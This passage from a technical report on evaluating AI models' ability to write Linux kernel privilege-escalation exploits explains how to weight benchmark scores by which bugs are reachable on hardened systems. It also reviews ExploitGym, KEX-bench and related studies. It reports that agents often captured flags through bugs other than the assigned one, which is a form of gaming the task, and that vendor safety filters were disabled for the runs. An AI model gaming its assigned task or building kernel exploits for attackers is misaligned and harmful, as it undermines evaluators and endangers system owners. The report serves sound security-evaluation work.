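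| User namespaces and io_uring blocked | 3 | 1 | 5% | 33% |

The raw success rate is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The reachable yield is 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.3 × 5%, or 26 per cent. Success among reachable entries is 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 33%, or 45 per cent. Coverage is 100 per cent, because every profile has at least one solved exploit that can run.

The yield is about half the raw rate, mostly because the restrictions put some bugs out of the model's reach. On the bugs it can reach, the model does nearly as well as before.

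The coverage figure depends on a single solved exploit, the one that has no special requirements. If the model had failed on that exploit, the raw rate would be 45 per cent and the yield 21 per cent. Coverage would fall to 70 per cent, because none of the remaining solved exploits runs on the most restrictive profile. An evaluator who reports coverage should therefore also report what it would be without the solved exploit that raises it most.

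Coverage also rises with the size of the corpus, even if the model gets no better. A model that solves each reachable entry with a probability of one third has a 70 per cent chance of solving at least one of three entries and a 98 per cent chance of solving at least one of ten. Comparing coverage between corpora of different sizes is therefore misleading.

### The normalisation trap

The evaluator can also calculate the yield by giving each entry a weight equal to the share of systems on which it is reachable, though this method can easily lead to a mistake. An entry that needs user namespaces gets 0.4, one that needs io_uring gets 0.7, and one that needs nothing special gets 1. The solved entries have a total weight of 5.2, and dividing that by the 20 entries gives the same yield as before, 26 per cent.

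Dividing by the sum of the weights, 10.7, as is usual for a weighted average, gives 48.6 per cent, which is almost the same as the raw rate and so loses nearly all of the correction. Gelman's weighted average and the score that Zhang and colleagues derive both divide by the sum of the weights, so a standard software package may well do it by default.

Dividing this way is correct in a survey, where a weight reflects how many people a respondent represents. But here an entry's weight of 0.4 means the exploit can't run on 60 per cent of systems, and the calculation has to count those cases as failures.

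A more extreme case makes the mistake obvious. If half of all the systems moved into a sandbox where none of the 20 bugs was reachable, every entry's weight would halve. The yield would fall to 13 per cent and coverage to 50 per cent. The figure divided by the sum of the weights would still be 48.6 per cent, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together. (Success among reachable entries has no value on the sandbox profile, where R(d) is zero. The evaluator has to leave that profile out of the average and report how much weight it had.)

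The 48.6 per cent is a narrower measure, the chance that the model had solved the bug in a randomly chosen reachable combination of system and bug. The average system in the example exposes 53.5 per cent of the corpus, and 53.5% × 48.6% gives the yield of 26 per cent. Reporting both factors shows how much of a low yield comes from restricted access and how much from the model's failures. The 48.6 per cent differs from the 45 per cent above because it counts each reachable combination equally, so the most restrictive profile, with only three reachable entries, has less influence.

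### Patched bugs as stand-ins for future ones

By the time a kernelCTF exploit reaches an AI test, a fix for the bug normally exists. Google processes a submission only after the exploit is public and at least 30 days after the vulnerability's disclosure, a delay it recommends to give the industry time to patch. If the comparison of record and profile includes the kernel version, almost every entry will be unreachable on an up-to-date system, and the yield will be close to zero.

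Including the kernel version in r(i,d) is right for an organisation that wants to know whether these exploits would work on its machines today. Someone who wants to know what the model could do with next year's bugs should leave the version out and keep the other tags, so that each entry stands in for future bugs with similar requirements. The two scores can differ greatly, so a report has to state which one it gives.

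*New Report*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about performance on future kernel bugs are claims about generalized accuracy.

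It also requires the corpus to resemble future bugs, and there is little reason to expect a close match. Gelman points out that post-stratification treats the data as a random sample within each group, but entries produced by a race for bounty payments are far from random. An evaluator can at least test how much the mix of entries affects the results. In the example, 60 per cent of entries need only user namespaces and 15 per cent need nothing special. If those shares were 30 and 45 per cent, with the same success rate in each group, the raw rate would fall from 50 to 45 per cent while the yield would rise from 26 to 30. Both changes depend on one success in three for the group that needs nothing special, so they are only a rough guide.

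Reweighting can't account for bugs missing from the corpus. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) presents a method for predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its results on another, and the method requires the two sets of tasks to overlap. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a paper on the quality of survey samples, similarly notes that weighting cannot correct for population groups with no respondents. If no corpus entry involves the rxrpc module, a server that loads the module gets the same score as one that doesn't. The evaluator can only add suitable entries or state that the score excludes that code.

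Dividing the entries more finely creates more of these gaps. Eight yes-or-no preconditions have 256 possible combinations, so a corpus of 20 entries would leave nearly all of them empty. Surveys have the same problem. *Comment* (2007), a published response to Gelman's article, warns that many groups will have very few respondents or none. It is better to start with the few preconditions that differ most between the profiles, such as user namespaces and io_uring.

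### When the model has to try again

The formulas assume that a model that solved an entry on the test machine would also solve it on any profile that exposes the bug. Zhang and colleagues make the equivalent assumption for benchmarks in general, letting the mix of questions change between the test and actual use but keeping the chance of success on each kind of question the same. With kernel exploits, that chance may change because a restricted system may have a different kernel build or extra defences, or may lack a feature that the exploit used in a later step.

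The evaluator doesn't need a new test if the profile closes every path to the vulnerable code. If the profile provides everything the model's exploit used but has a different build or extra defences, the evaluator can start by running the saved exploit on it. Success confirms the credit, but failure shows only that this version of the exploit doesn't work, because the model might have adapted it if tested on that system.

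A full rerun, in which the model attempts the task again on the restricted system, is necessary when the saved exploit fails although the bug is still reachable. It is also necessary when the profile blocks something that only the exploit needed, such as the user namespace used by the exploit for the earlier io_uring bug. Recording a failure in these cases without a rerun could understate what the model can do.

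*ExploitGym* tested each task once and then reran only the solved tasks with the defences on. This saves money, but it mixes the effect of the defences with chance. If a model could repeat each of its successes 70 per cent of the time, ten solved tasks would produce about seven successes on a second attempt even if the system had not changed. Some of the tasks it failed the first time might succeed on the second, but *ExploitGym* did not rerun those. Running all the reachable entries the same number of times with and without the defences avoids this bias.

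The cost should be manageable for a small corpus. GPT-5.5's attempts in *ExploitGym* averaged an estimated $35 each, including non-kernel tasks. In the worked example, the two restricted profiles have nine reachable combinations of profile and entry. Three attempts at each would cost about $930, or perhaps somewhat more if kernel tasks cost more than average.

The tags must also describe the exploit that the model actually wrote. Across *ExploitGym*'s three domains, GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks but used the specified bug in only 120 of them. The benchmark excludes the other 90 from its main success count, which is reasonable for comparing models on a particular bug. Someone estimating the threat to real systems might want to include them, but would have to identify and tag the bug used in each task and count each distinct bug only once, because several runs may have used the same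 easy flaw.

### Unknown tags and unknown settings

When some tags are unknown, the score becomes a range. For example, if three of the six solved namespace entries may or may not need a namespace, the yield is between 26 per cent (all three do) and 35 per cent (none do). This range accounts for the unknown tags but not for the uncertainty from testing only 20 entries.

An unknown tag on an unsolved entry doesn't affect the yield or coverage, because there is no exploit to run. So the evaluator should check the solved entries first. On a corpus where the model solves few tasks, this removes most of the labelling work.

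To find the limits of success among reachable entries, the evaluator has to set the unknown tags of solved and unsolved entries in opposite directions, because unsolved entries count in the denominator. On the most restrictive profile in the example, the model solved one of three reachable entries. If two namespace entries, one solved and one unsolved, have unknown tags, the result is 2/4, or 50 per cent, when only the solved one is reachable, and 1/4, or 25 per cent, when only the unsolved one is. Setting both tags the same way gives a narrower range, from 1/3, or 33 per cent, if both entries need a namespace, to 2/5, or 40 per cent, if neither does.

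An unknown setting in a profile can matter more than several unknown tags, because it affects every entry that depends on it. If the second profile in the example did permit user namespaces, seven more solved exploits could run there, and the yield would rise from 26 to 36.5 per cent. Checking that setting on an installed machine would therefore be a better use of time than rereading three exploit write-ups.

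### How much 20 entries can support

One success in three on the most restrictive profile is very weak evidence. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, report that exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. The Wilson interval is 6 to 79 per cent, which is still too wide to tell whether the model is good or bad at exploiting what a hardened system exposes.

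The usual formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, can be much worse. If the model had solved none of the three, the formula would give an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, as though failure were certain, while the exact interval would reach 71 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that the formula's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 questions.

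A rough estimate of the yield's uncertainty starts by multiplying each entry's weight by its success to get a score. In the example, these scores average 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of entries, 20, gives a standard error of 6.8 percentage points and an approximate 95 per cent interval of 13 to 39 per cent. With so few entries, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

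Pollsters often summarise the cost of weighting as an effective sample size. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

Design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean weight)²

Effective sample size = number of responses / design effect

A design effect of 3 means that the weighted sample is only as precise as a simple random sample one third of its size. In the worked example, the entry weights give a design effect of 1.17 and an effective sample size of about 17. These figures are too reassuring about how little precision the weighting loses. The formula applies to an average calculated by dividing by the sum of the weights, and the yield isn't one. *balance* (2023), a paper about a software package for survey weighting, explains that the formula also assumes the weights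 are unrelated to the outcome. Exploits that need little access may be harder to write, which would break that assumption. The effective sample size also doesn't show that the result for the most restrictive profile comes from three entries.

Related entries reduce the information further because their results tend to rise and fall together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors to account for this. For every pair of entries in the same cluster, the evaluator multiplies the two entries' differences from the overall average. The evaluator then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by N², adds the square of the ordinary standard error, and takes the square root. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

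If the 12 namespace entries in the kernel example were two families of six similar bugs, and the model solved all of one family and none of the other, the standard error of the yield would rise from 6.8 to about 10.6 points. The corpus would then contain only ten clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also unreliable with so little data. They suggest a Bayesian model for such cases. A simpler precaution is to report the number of clusters beside the number of entries, as Miller advises.

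When a model attempts each entry several times, s(i) can be the share of attempts that succeeded, so the yield no longer depends on one lucky run. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts at each question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one attempt, and four attempts halve it. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

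For coverage, the evaluator also has to decide how many successes count as solving an entry. One success in five attempts may be enough if an attacker could try again, but a failed kernel exploit often crashes the machine and alerts its owner. A report should state the rule and the number of attempts.

### Machine counts or valuable targets

The weights so far have been shares of machines. They treat a test server and a payment server as equal, although an attacker would not. An evaluator can multiply each profile's share by the value of its typical machine, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1 again. (Dividing here is correct, because these weights describe how the systems of interest divide between profiles.)

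If machines on the most restrictive profile in the example were worth five times as much as the others, that profile's weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.68. The yield would fall from 26 to 14.5 per cent. Coverage would still be 100 per cent, but removing the one exploit that runs on that profile would reduce it to 32 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under the original weights. The value-weighted result therefore depends even more on the three entries that the evaluator knows least about.

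Weighting by machine count suits questions about a worm or criminal group that attacks whatever it finds, while weighting by value suits questions about an attacker who wants a particular bank or power company. But values are subjective, and someone who wants a low score can usually find values that produce one. It is safer to publish the machine-count score first, with the value-weighted score and a full list of the assumed values beside it.

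The evaluator should choose all the weightings before seeing the model's results. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) did this for a general-knowledge benchmark of 57 subjects. It scored 15 models with each subject weighted equally, with subjects weighted by their number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics. The choice of weighting changed the scores but not the ranking of the models.

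Kernel results might not be so stable, since one setting can remove a large part of the corpus. A second model might solve all three io_uring entries, all three entries that need nothing special, and only two of the namespace entries. Its raw rate would be 40 per cent, below the first model's 50, but its reachable yield would be 29.5 per cent, above the first model's 26. A developer who compared only raw rates would misjudge which model is the greater threat to these systems.

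If one item dominates the weighting, the score should also be calculated without it. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how language models refuse requests, weighted 24 models by their use. One model received 40 per cent of the weight, leaving the equivalent of only 5.3 equally weighted models. *PowerBench* repeated the analysis without that model, which raised the number to 12.4, but kept the original weighting for its main result because it reflected actual use. An evaluator whose estimate includes Android could likewise calculate the score with and without phones.

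### A minimum reporting table

Practices for reporting AI evaluations are still developing. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The items below would let a reader check a score on a kernel exploit corpus and recalculate it for different systems. The right-hand column uses the worked example.

| Item | What to report | Worked example |
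|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Number of entries, distinct vulnerabilities and clusters | 20 entries, with clusters still to be identified |
| Question | These exact bugs or future bugs with similar needs, and whether r(i,d) includes the kernel version | Future bugs, version left out |
| Attacker | Starting account or container, and its rights | Ordinary account |
| Profiles | Settings, builds and date for each profile | Three invented profiles |
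| Weights | Source of the shares, and whether they count machines, accounts or value | Machines: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Attempts | Number per entry, rule for counting a success, and any reruns on restricted systems | One attempt, no reruns |
| Raw success rate | Count, percentage and interval | 10 of 20, 50% (Wilson interval 30% to 70%) |
| Reachable yield | Percentage and standard error, adjusted for clusters where there are any | 26% (6.8 points, before adjusting for clusters) |
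| Success among reachable entries | Counts for every profile, as well as the average | 10 of 20, 3 of 6 and 1 of 3, average 45% |
| Coverage | Percentage, and the result without the most influential success | 100%, or 70% without it |
| Unknowns | Number of unknown tags and settings, with the best and worst scores | None |
| Other weightings | Scores under alternatives chosen in advance | Yield of 14.5% with value weights |
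| Data | The tags, profiles and result for each entry, in a form that others can reuse | The two tables above |

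## What AI evaluations found when kernel access was restricted

To calculate the scores in the previous section, an evaluator needs to know which tasks a model solved and what access it had. Published AI evaluations report only part of this. *ExploitGym*, from May 2026, is especially useful because it tested models on kernel tasks with user namespaces available and repeated some tests with a setting meant to block access to them.

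### ExploitGym with protections off and on

Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 193 concern the Linux kernel, and the rest involve ordinary programs or V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each kernel task, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, a description of the bug and a short program that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to write an exploit that captures the flag. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, inside a sandbox that limits its Linux capabilities and namespaces.

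The researchers first ran all the tasks with the protections off, which for the kernel meant disabling KASLR and allowing user namespaces. They then turned the protections on and reran each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Share of 193 | Solved again, protections on | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 11.4% | 8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6.2% | 3 | 1.6% |
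| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |

Three other models solved no kernel tasks. The developers' usual safety filters were off during these runs. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, so the table shows what the models can do without those filters rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

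The time limit probably lowered the results. Across all three kinds of task, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent and Mythos Preview on 24 per cent. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

Some of the 193 tasks may also be impossible for an attacker with an ordinary account. Every kernelCTF bug has a proven exploit, but a syzbot report shows only that a bug can corrupt memory or cause a similar error. As Pu and colleagues point out, syzbot tests the whole kernel, including interfaces closed to unprivileged users. *ExploitGym* reports that each syzbot program triggered its bug on the right kernel, but doesn't describe running the programs from inside the agent's sandbox. If the agent couldn't reach some of these bugs from there, GPT-5.5's success rate on the solvable tasks was higher than 11.4 per cent. Separate results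 for kernelCTF and syzbot tasks would help to settle this.

### What the drop from 22 to 8 can mean

Eight of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked in reruns that forbade user namespaces and turned on KASLR. The published results don't separate the effects of these two changes, so an exploit that failed may have needed a user namespace or relied on knowing the kernel's address. The number that would work on a system that only forbids user namespaces could therefore be higher than 8.

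The two switches allow four combinations, and the paper has kernel results for two of them.

| KASLR | User namespaces | Systems with similar defaults | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Open | Few, if any | 22 | 12 |
| On | Open | Debian 12 and 13, Ubuntu 22.04 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Off | Closed | Few, if any | Not reported | Not reported |
| On | Closed | Ubuntu 26.04 | 8 | 3 |

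The second row matters most for deployment weighting because it covers several widely used distributions. Apart from chance variation, GPT-5.5's result in that row should lie between 8 and 22, which is too wide a range for a useful score. Running all 193 kernel tasks once in each of the two missing combinations would cost about $13,300, based on GPT-5.5's average of about $35 a task.

Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench*, a benchmark of V8 bugs, that testing with deployed defences off can "change the capability being measured", because defeating a defence takes skills that the easier test doesn't require. This objection applies to KASLR, which most attackers would have to deal with. It is weaker for user namespaces, because many real systems leave them open by default. Closing them changes which bugs an attacker can reach, and being better at exploiting a bug doesn't help a model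 that can't reach it.

The namespace switch also may not have worked on every kernel. The researchers used a setting called kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone, which may be one that some distributors add to the kernel themselves. The benchmark's kernels come from Google's kernelCTF images and from syzbot, and the paper doesn't list which ones support the setting. On a kernel without it, user namespaces could have stayed open during the rerun. An evaluator can check by starting each kernel, looking for the setting, and then trying to create a namespace from the agent's own account. Trying to create a namespace is the more important check because the sandbox has its own namespace rules.

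Even if the switch worked, the success rate among reachable tasks can't be calculated, because the paper doesn't say how many tasks remained reachable. Suppose that 68 to 84 per cent of the 193 tasks needed user namespaces, as in the first estimate for KEX-bench earlier. Between 31 and 62 tasks would then remain reachable, and 8 successes would be 13 to 26 per cent of them. That is higher than the 11.4 per cent with everything open, so GPT-5.5 could have lost nearly two thirds of its successes without becoming any less effective against the bugs it could still reach. The two corpora may differ a good deal, though, so this calculation only shows how much depends on the missing number.

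### When the agent uses a different bug

Like GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview captured many flags in *ExploitGym* through bugs other than the assigned one. Over all three kinds of task, it captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes. To decide which flags count, an AI judge reads the record of the agent's work and checks whether the agent used the intended bug.

The researchers read the records and found that agents most often switched to a more powerful flaw they had noticed nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, an agent decided the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked for another, by reading source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program many test inputs. The researchers also note that agents may already know of flaws in older software.

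The corpus entry's precondition tags are wrong for these exploits. Suppose a task concerns an nftables bug that needs a user namespace, and the agent captures the flag through an io_uring bug that doesn't. An evaluator using the entry's tags would treat the exploit as harmless on a server that forbids user namespaces, although it would run there if io_uring were available. If the agent's substitute needs more access than the assigned bug, the evaluator could instead count the exploit as a threat to servers where it wouldn't run.

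The reruns covered only successes, so they exclude any kernel exploit that used a different bug. If some of those exploits needed little access, the 8 underestimates what GPT-5.5 could do on a restricted system. The flag counts aren't broken down by task type, so the size of this effect on the kernel results is unknown.

The judging is fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all of their labels, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56. The Claude judge, which alone scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, mistook an unrelated bug for the intended one in 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits, or 7 per cent. If it wrongly accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate in Mythos Preview's runs, about five of that model's 157 successes used an unrelated bug.

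### KEX-bench measures a shorter step

Jang and colleagues set agents a smaller goal. Each of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks asks for one particular effect on the kernel:

- Nine ask the agent to find the kernel's randomised address.
- Six ask it to redirect the kernel's execution to a chosen address.
- Six ask it to read protected memory, and four to write to it.

An automatic checker tests for exactly that effect with new target values on every run, so a crash or a copied answer doesn't count. The agent has up to 200 tool calls and can use a debugger and read the kernel's source code. It always gets a description of the bug and the patch, and in one of the two versions it also gets a reference proof of concept, a program that already triggers the bug.

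The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 14 of the 25 tasks without the reference program and 23 with it. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex solved 5 without it and 12 with it. Without the program, Opus 4.6 triggered a confirmed kernel fault on 21 tasks, so in some of its failures it reached the bug but couldn't control the result.

In *ExploitGym*, the same Opus 4.6 solved one kernel task out of 193 (0.5 per cent), also starting from a program that triggers the bug. Access alone can't explain the gap between this rate and the 92 per cent on KEX-bench, because both benchmarks were run under permissive conditions. The main difference is probably that taking over a system requires an attacker to combine several effects like those in KEX-bench, without the benchmark's help. A deployment weighting applied to KEX-bench therefore estimates how often a model could take one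 step towards an attack on real systems, and the result shouldn't be reported alongside a score for complete exploits.

Results also depended on the coding agent running the model. With the reference program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, under the same prompt, tools and budget.

### KEX-bench results by precondition

Jang and colleagues built their test kernels with the necessary subsystems enabled, but they don't report a general setting for user namespaces or io_uring. User namespaces were open on at least one kernel, because in a case study of CVE-2023-4004, a netfilter bug, an agent's program entered a new user namespace and then triggered the bug. This is better evidence that the bug can be reached with rights from a user namespace than knowing only which subsystem it is in.

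An appendix lists the result of each task without the reference program. Combined with the earlier first guesses about each subsystem, it allows a rough split of Opus 4.6's 14 successes:

- 8 of the 17 tasks that probably need a user namespace
- 3 of the 4 BPF tasks, which probably need BPF to be open to ordinary users
- 3 of the 4 tasks whose requirements are unknown

With the reference program, Opus 4.6 failed two tasks: CVE-2023-4004, which no agent solved, and one of the six tasks about redirecting execution. Five of those six involve bugs in networking code and one involves a bug in BPF. The published totals therefore imply that Opus 4.6 solved all 4 unknown tasks and either 15 of the 17 namespace tasks and all 4 BPF tasks, or 16 namespace tasks and 3 BPF tasks.

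The next table shows the yield on three kinds of system. The ranges reflect tasks whose requirements are unknown and, in the last column, uncertainty about the second failure as well.

| System | Without the reference program | With the reference program |
|---|---|---|
| Test machine as built | 14 of 25 (56%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| User namespaces closed, BPF open | 3 to 6 (12% to 24%) | 3 to 8 (12% to 32%) |
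| User namespaces and BPF both closed | 0 to 3 (0% to 12%) | 0 to 4 (0% to 16%) |

The reference program raised the raw success rate by 36 percentage points, but at least seven of the nine extra successes came from tasks that probably need a user namespace. Most of the gain would disappear on a system that doesn't allow user namespaces.

If half the systems of interest matched the test machine and the other half closed user namespaces but left BPF open, the reachable yield would be 34 to 40 per cent without the reference program and 52 to 62 per cent with it. The even split is invented, and the tags are still guesses based on subsystem. Reading the write-ups for the three bugs with unknown requirements would narrow the ranges considerably.

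Without the reference program, Opus 4.6 did better on the tasks that may not need a user namespace (6 of 8) than on those that probably do (8 of 17). With so few tasks, the gap could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that loses access to most of a corpus will also do badly on the rest.

### How often a success repeats

Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on all 25 Linux tasks, with the reference program. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of them, an average of 40.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 29 to 53 per cent, allowing for the choice of tasks. Across the five runs, the model solved 21 different tasks at least once, so the tasks it solved varied more from run to run than the totals show.

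The five runs contain 51 successes across 21 tasks, so a task that the model solved in one run had between a 38 and a 72 per cent chance of success in another. The lower figure assumes that the successes were spread as evenly as possible across the tasks, and the higher figure assumes that they were concentrated on as few tasks as possible.

Pu and colleagues found a higher repeat rate in their study of agents that reproduce kernel bugs. Their stronger agent crashed the kernel in 56 of 100 cases on its first run and 52 on its second. It succeeded both times in 45 cases, or 80 per cent of its first successes. Crashing a kernel is easier than controlling it, which may explain the higher rate.

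How much the restrictions contributed to the drop in *ExploitGym*'s reruns depends on which of these rates applies. If GPT-5.5 repeated 80 per cent of its successes with no change in protections, it would have succeeded again on about 18 of its 22, and chance would account for less than a third of the 14 it lost. If it repeated only 38 per cent, it would have succeeded again on about 8, which matches the actual result, and the restrictions might have had no effect. That seems unlikely, given how many kernel exploits need a user namespace, but the published figures don't rule it out.

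Rerunning only the successes also misses tasks that an agent might solve on a second attempt. In the bug-reproduction study, the agent succeeded on its second run in 7 of the 44 cases it had failed on the first. GPT-5.5 failed 171 kernel tasks in its first run. If it solved 2 per cent of those on a second attempt with the protections on, its total with protections would rise from 8 to about 11.

### Which bugs agents could reproduce

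Of the three studies, the one by Pu and colleagues gives the most detail on what makes a kernel bug hard for an agent. The table shows results for the stronger setting, a version of GPT-5.1, which averaged 19 minutes and $4 per case.

| Property of the bug | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| No race condition | 49 of 76 | 64% |
| Out-of-bounds access, no race | 13 of 15 | 87% |
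| Use-after-free or double free, no race | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| In netfilter | 18 of 34 | 53% |
| In other networking code | 28 of 50 | 56% |
| In BPF | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Elsewhere in the kernel | 6 of 9 | 67% |

A race condition appears only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment, so an agent may understand the bug and still fail to trigger it. In a use-after-free, the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, and in a double free it releases the same memory twice. An agent has to trace both errors through the life of an object. An out-of-bounds access, where the kernel reads or writes past the end of an object, is usually simpler to trace. The difference between these bug types remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for race conditions.

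The model's success rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent when the researchers removed the developers' commit messages from the patches. The rate did not differ significantly between patches from before the model's training cutoff (59 per cent) and those from after it (52 per cent), which is some evidence that the model was not simply recalling published exploits.

The evaluations found no significant difference in success rate between subsystems. This helps with weighting because the subsystem often determines which preconditions apply. If a model does about equally well on every subsystem, its yield on a restricted system is roughly its raw success rate multiplied by the share of the corpus that remains reachable. But the evidence for equal performance is weak. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate on the 34 netfilter bugs runs from 37 to 69 per cent, so the evaluations could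 have missed a fairly large difference.

Without proper tags, the same counts allow a wide range of yields. Suppose a system closes user namespaces, every netfilter bug needs one, and the BPF bugs and the bugs elsewhere in the kernel stay reachable. Then 10 of the 56 reproduced bugs remain if every bug in other networking code also needs a namespace, and 38 remain if none does, so the yield would be between 10 and 38 per cent of the corpus. The true figure is probably closer to 10 per cent, because many recent kernelCTF bugs were in net/sched, which usually requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, but confirming this would require tagging the 50 cases.

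Lack of access inside the test explains only some of the failures. The stronger agent used a debugger to set a breakpoint in the kernel in 29 of its failed cases, and execution reached it every time. The researchers also studied 13 cases that have a public write-up but that no version of their agent solved. Eight failed because the agent misunderstood the cause of the bug, and two because it couldn't win a race condition. The other three failed because of the test environment, such as differences in kernel configuration. Those three shouldn't count against the model, and an evaluator could find such cases in advance by running a known trigger program on each test kernel.

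### What evaluators disclose about access

The table lists the settings a reader can learn from each description. For the study by Pu and colleagues, the table covers the paper's main text.

| Evaluation | Starting rights | User namespaces | io_uring | KASLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitGym* | Sandboxed process with limited Linux capabilities and namespaces | Open in the main runs, restricted in the reruns | No general setting | Off in the main runs, on in the reruns |
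| KEX-bench (Jang and colleagues) | Unprivileged user | No general setting, open on at least one kernel | No general setting | On, at least for tasks about finding the kernel's address |
| Bug reproduction (Pu and colleagues) | Ordinary programs, account type not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The last row matters because a program in user space can still run as root, and root can trigger bugs that an ordinary user can't. Pu and colleagues write that all their experiments ran from user space without extra kernel modules. Without the account type, a reader can't tell whether an ordinary user could have triggered all 56 reproduced bugs.

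A laboratory's summary of a benchmark can also leave out information. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of its own runs, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) state that the baseline had security mitigations off and that KASLR is one of the mitigations evaluators can switch on or off. They don't mention user namespaces or io_uring. Someone who read only this account would know that the kernel tasks were easier than a real attack, but not that the attacker could reach more kernel code than some distributions allow. Cheng and colleagues also write that all models had identical prompts, but according to the benchmark's paper, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

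Results on public kernelCTF targets are easier to interpret because Google publishes each target's configuration. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a kernelCTF win by researchers using an AI agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for the kernel work. The agent kept trying known techniques that didn't suit the target's memory management, and made progress only after a human expert corrected it and helped choose the method. The researchers conclude that complex bugs on a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. By "hardened" they mean defences against exploitation, since the bug was reachable on the target. Their conclusion fits Opus 4.6's single kernel success in *ExploitGym*, but GPT-5.5 solved eight kernel tasks with protections on and no human help, so the conclusion may not hold for stronger models or simpler bugs.

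The models in these studies are no longer the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on a wide range of "well-protected" systems without step-by-step human direction. The result of 8 of 193 should therefore not be treated as a current limit on what AI can do to a restricted kernel. But on a Linux server, "well-protected" could mean that user namespaces are closed, that KASLR and similar defences are on, or both, so a reader would need the test settings to know which deployments the claim covers.

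## What a low weighted score says about hardened targets

Suppose a model solves half of a corpus, but its reachable yield on servers that forbid unprivileged user namespaces is only 5 per cent. This means that few bugs in the corpus are both solvable by the model and reachable by an attacker on those servers. It doesn't show that the model is little threat to them, because the threat also depends on things the score doesn't measure, such as whether the model could find another way in.

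### One exploit can be enough

The yield is an average over the whole corpus, but an attacker needs only one exploit that works. A model can therefore have a very low yield on a class of systems and still be able to take over most of them.

Android is an extreme example. Jaeyoung Chung, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, estimates that researchers have exploited roughly 130 vulnerabilities in kernelCTF and that only about ten are candidates for gaining root on Android. The estimate appears in an account that Schaumann (2026) reposted in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*. A model with a one-in-ten chance of exploiting each of those ten bugs would exploit one on average, so its Android yield would be 0.8 per cent of the corpus. But if the results were independent, it would have a 65 per cent chance of exploiting at least one.

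The best reply is that an exploit stops working on a system once its owner installs the fix. The attacker then needs another exploit, and a model that can exploit many reachable bugs is more likely to supply one. The yield is therefore some guide to an attacker's prospects over a year, while coverage, the share of systems on which at least one solved exploit can run, is a better guide to the prospects on a given day. This reply is weaker when fixes arrive slowly, as they did for one of the two bugs below.

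### Copy Fail and Bad Epoll

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a vulnerability in the kernel's cryptographic interface. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) states that a user with a local account could gain root, and mentions no need for a user namespace or a Linux capability. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) says it affected every Ubuntu release before 26.04, although only some kernels on 14.04 and 16.04. Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* lists four security advisories for it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* confirms that it affected all clusters running OpenShift, the company's container platform.

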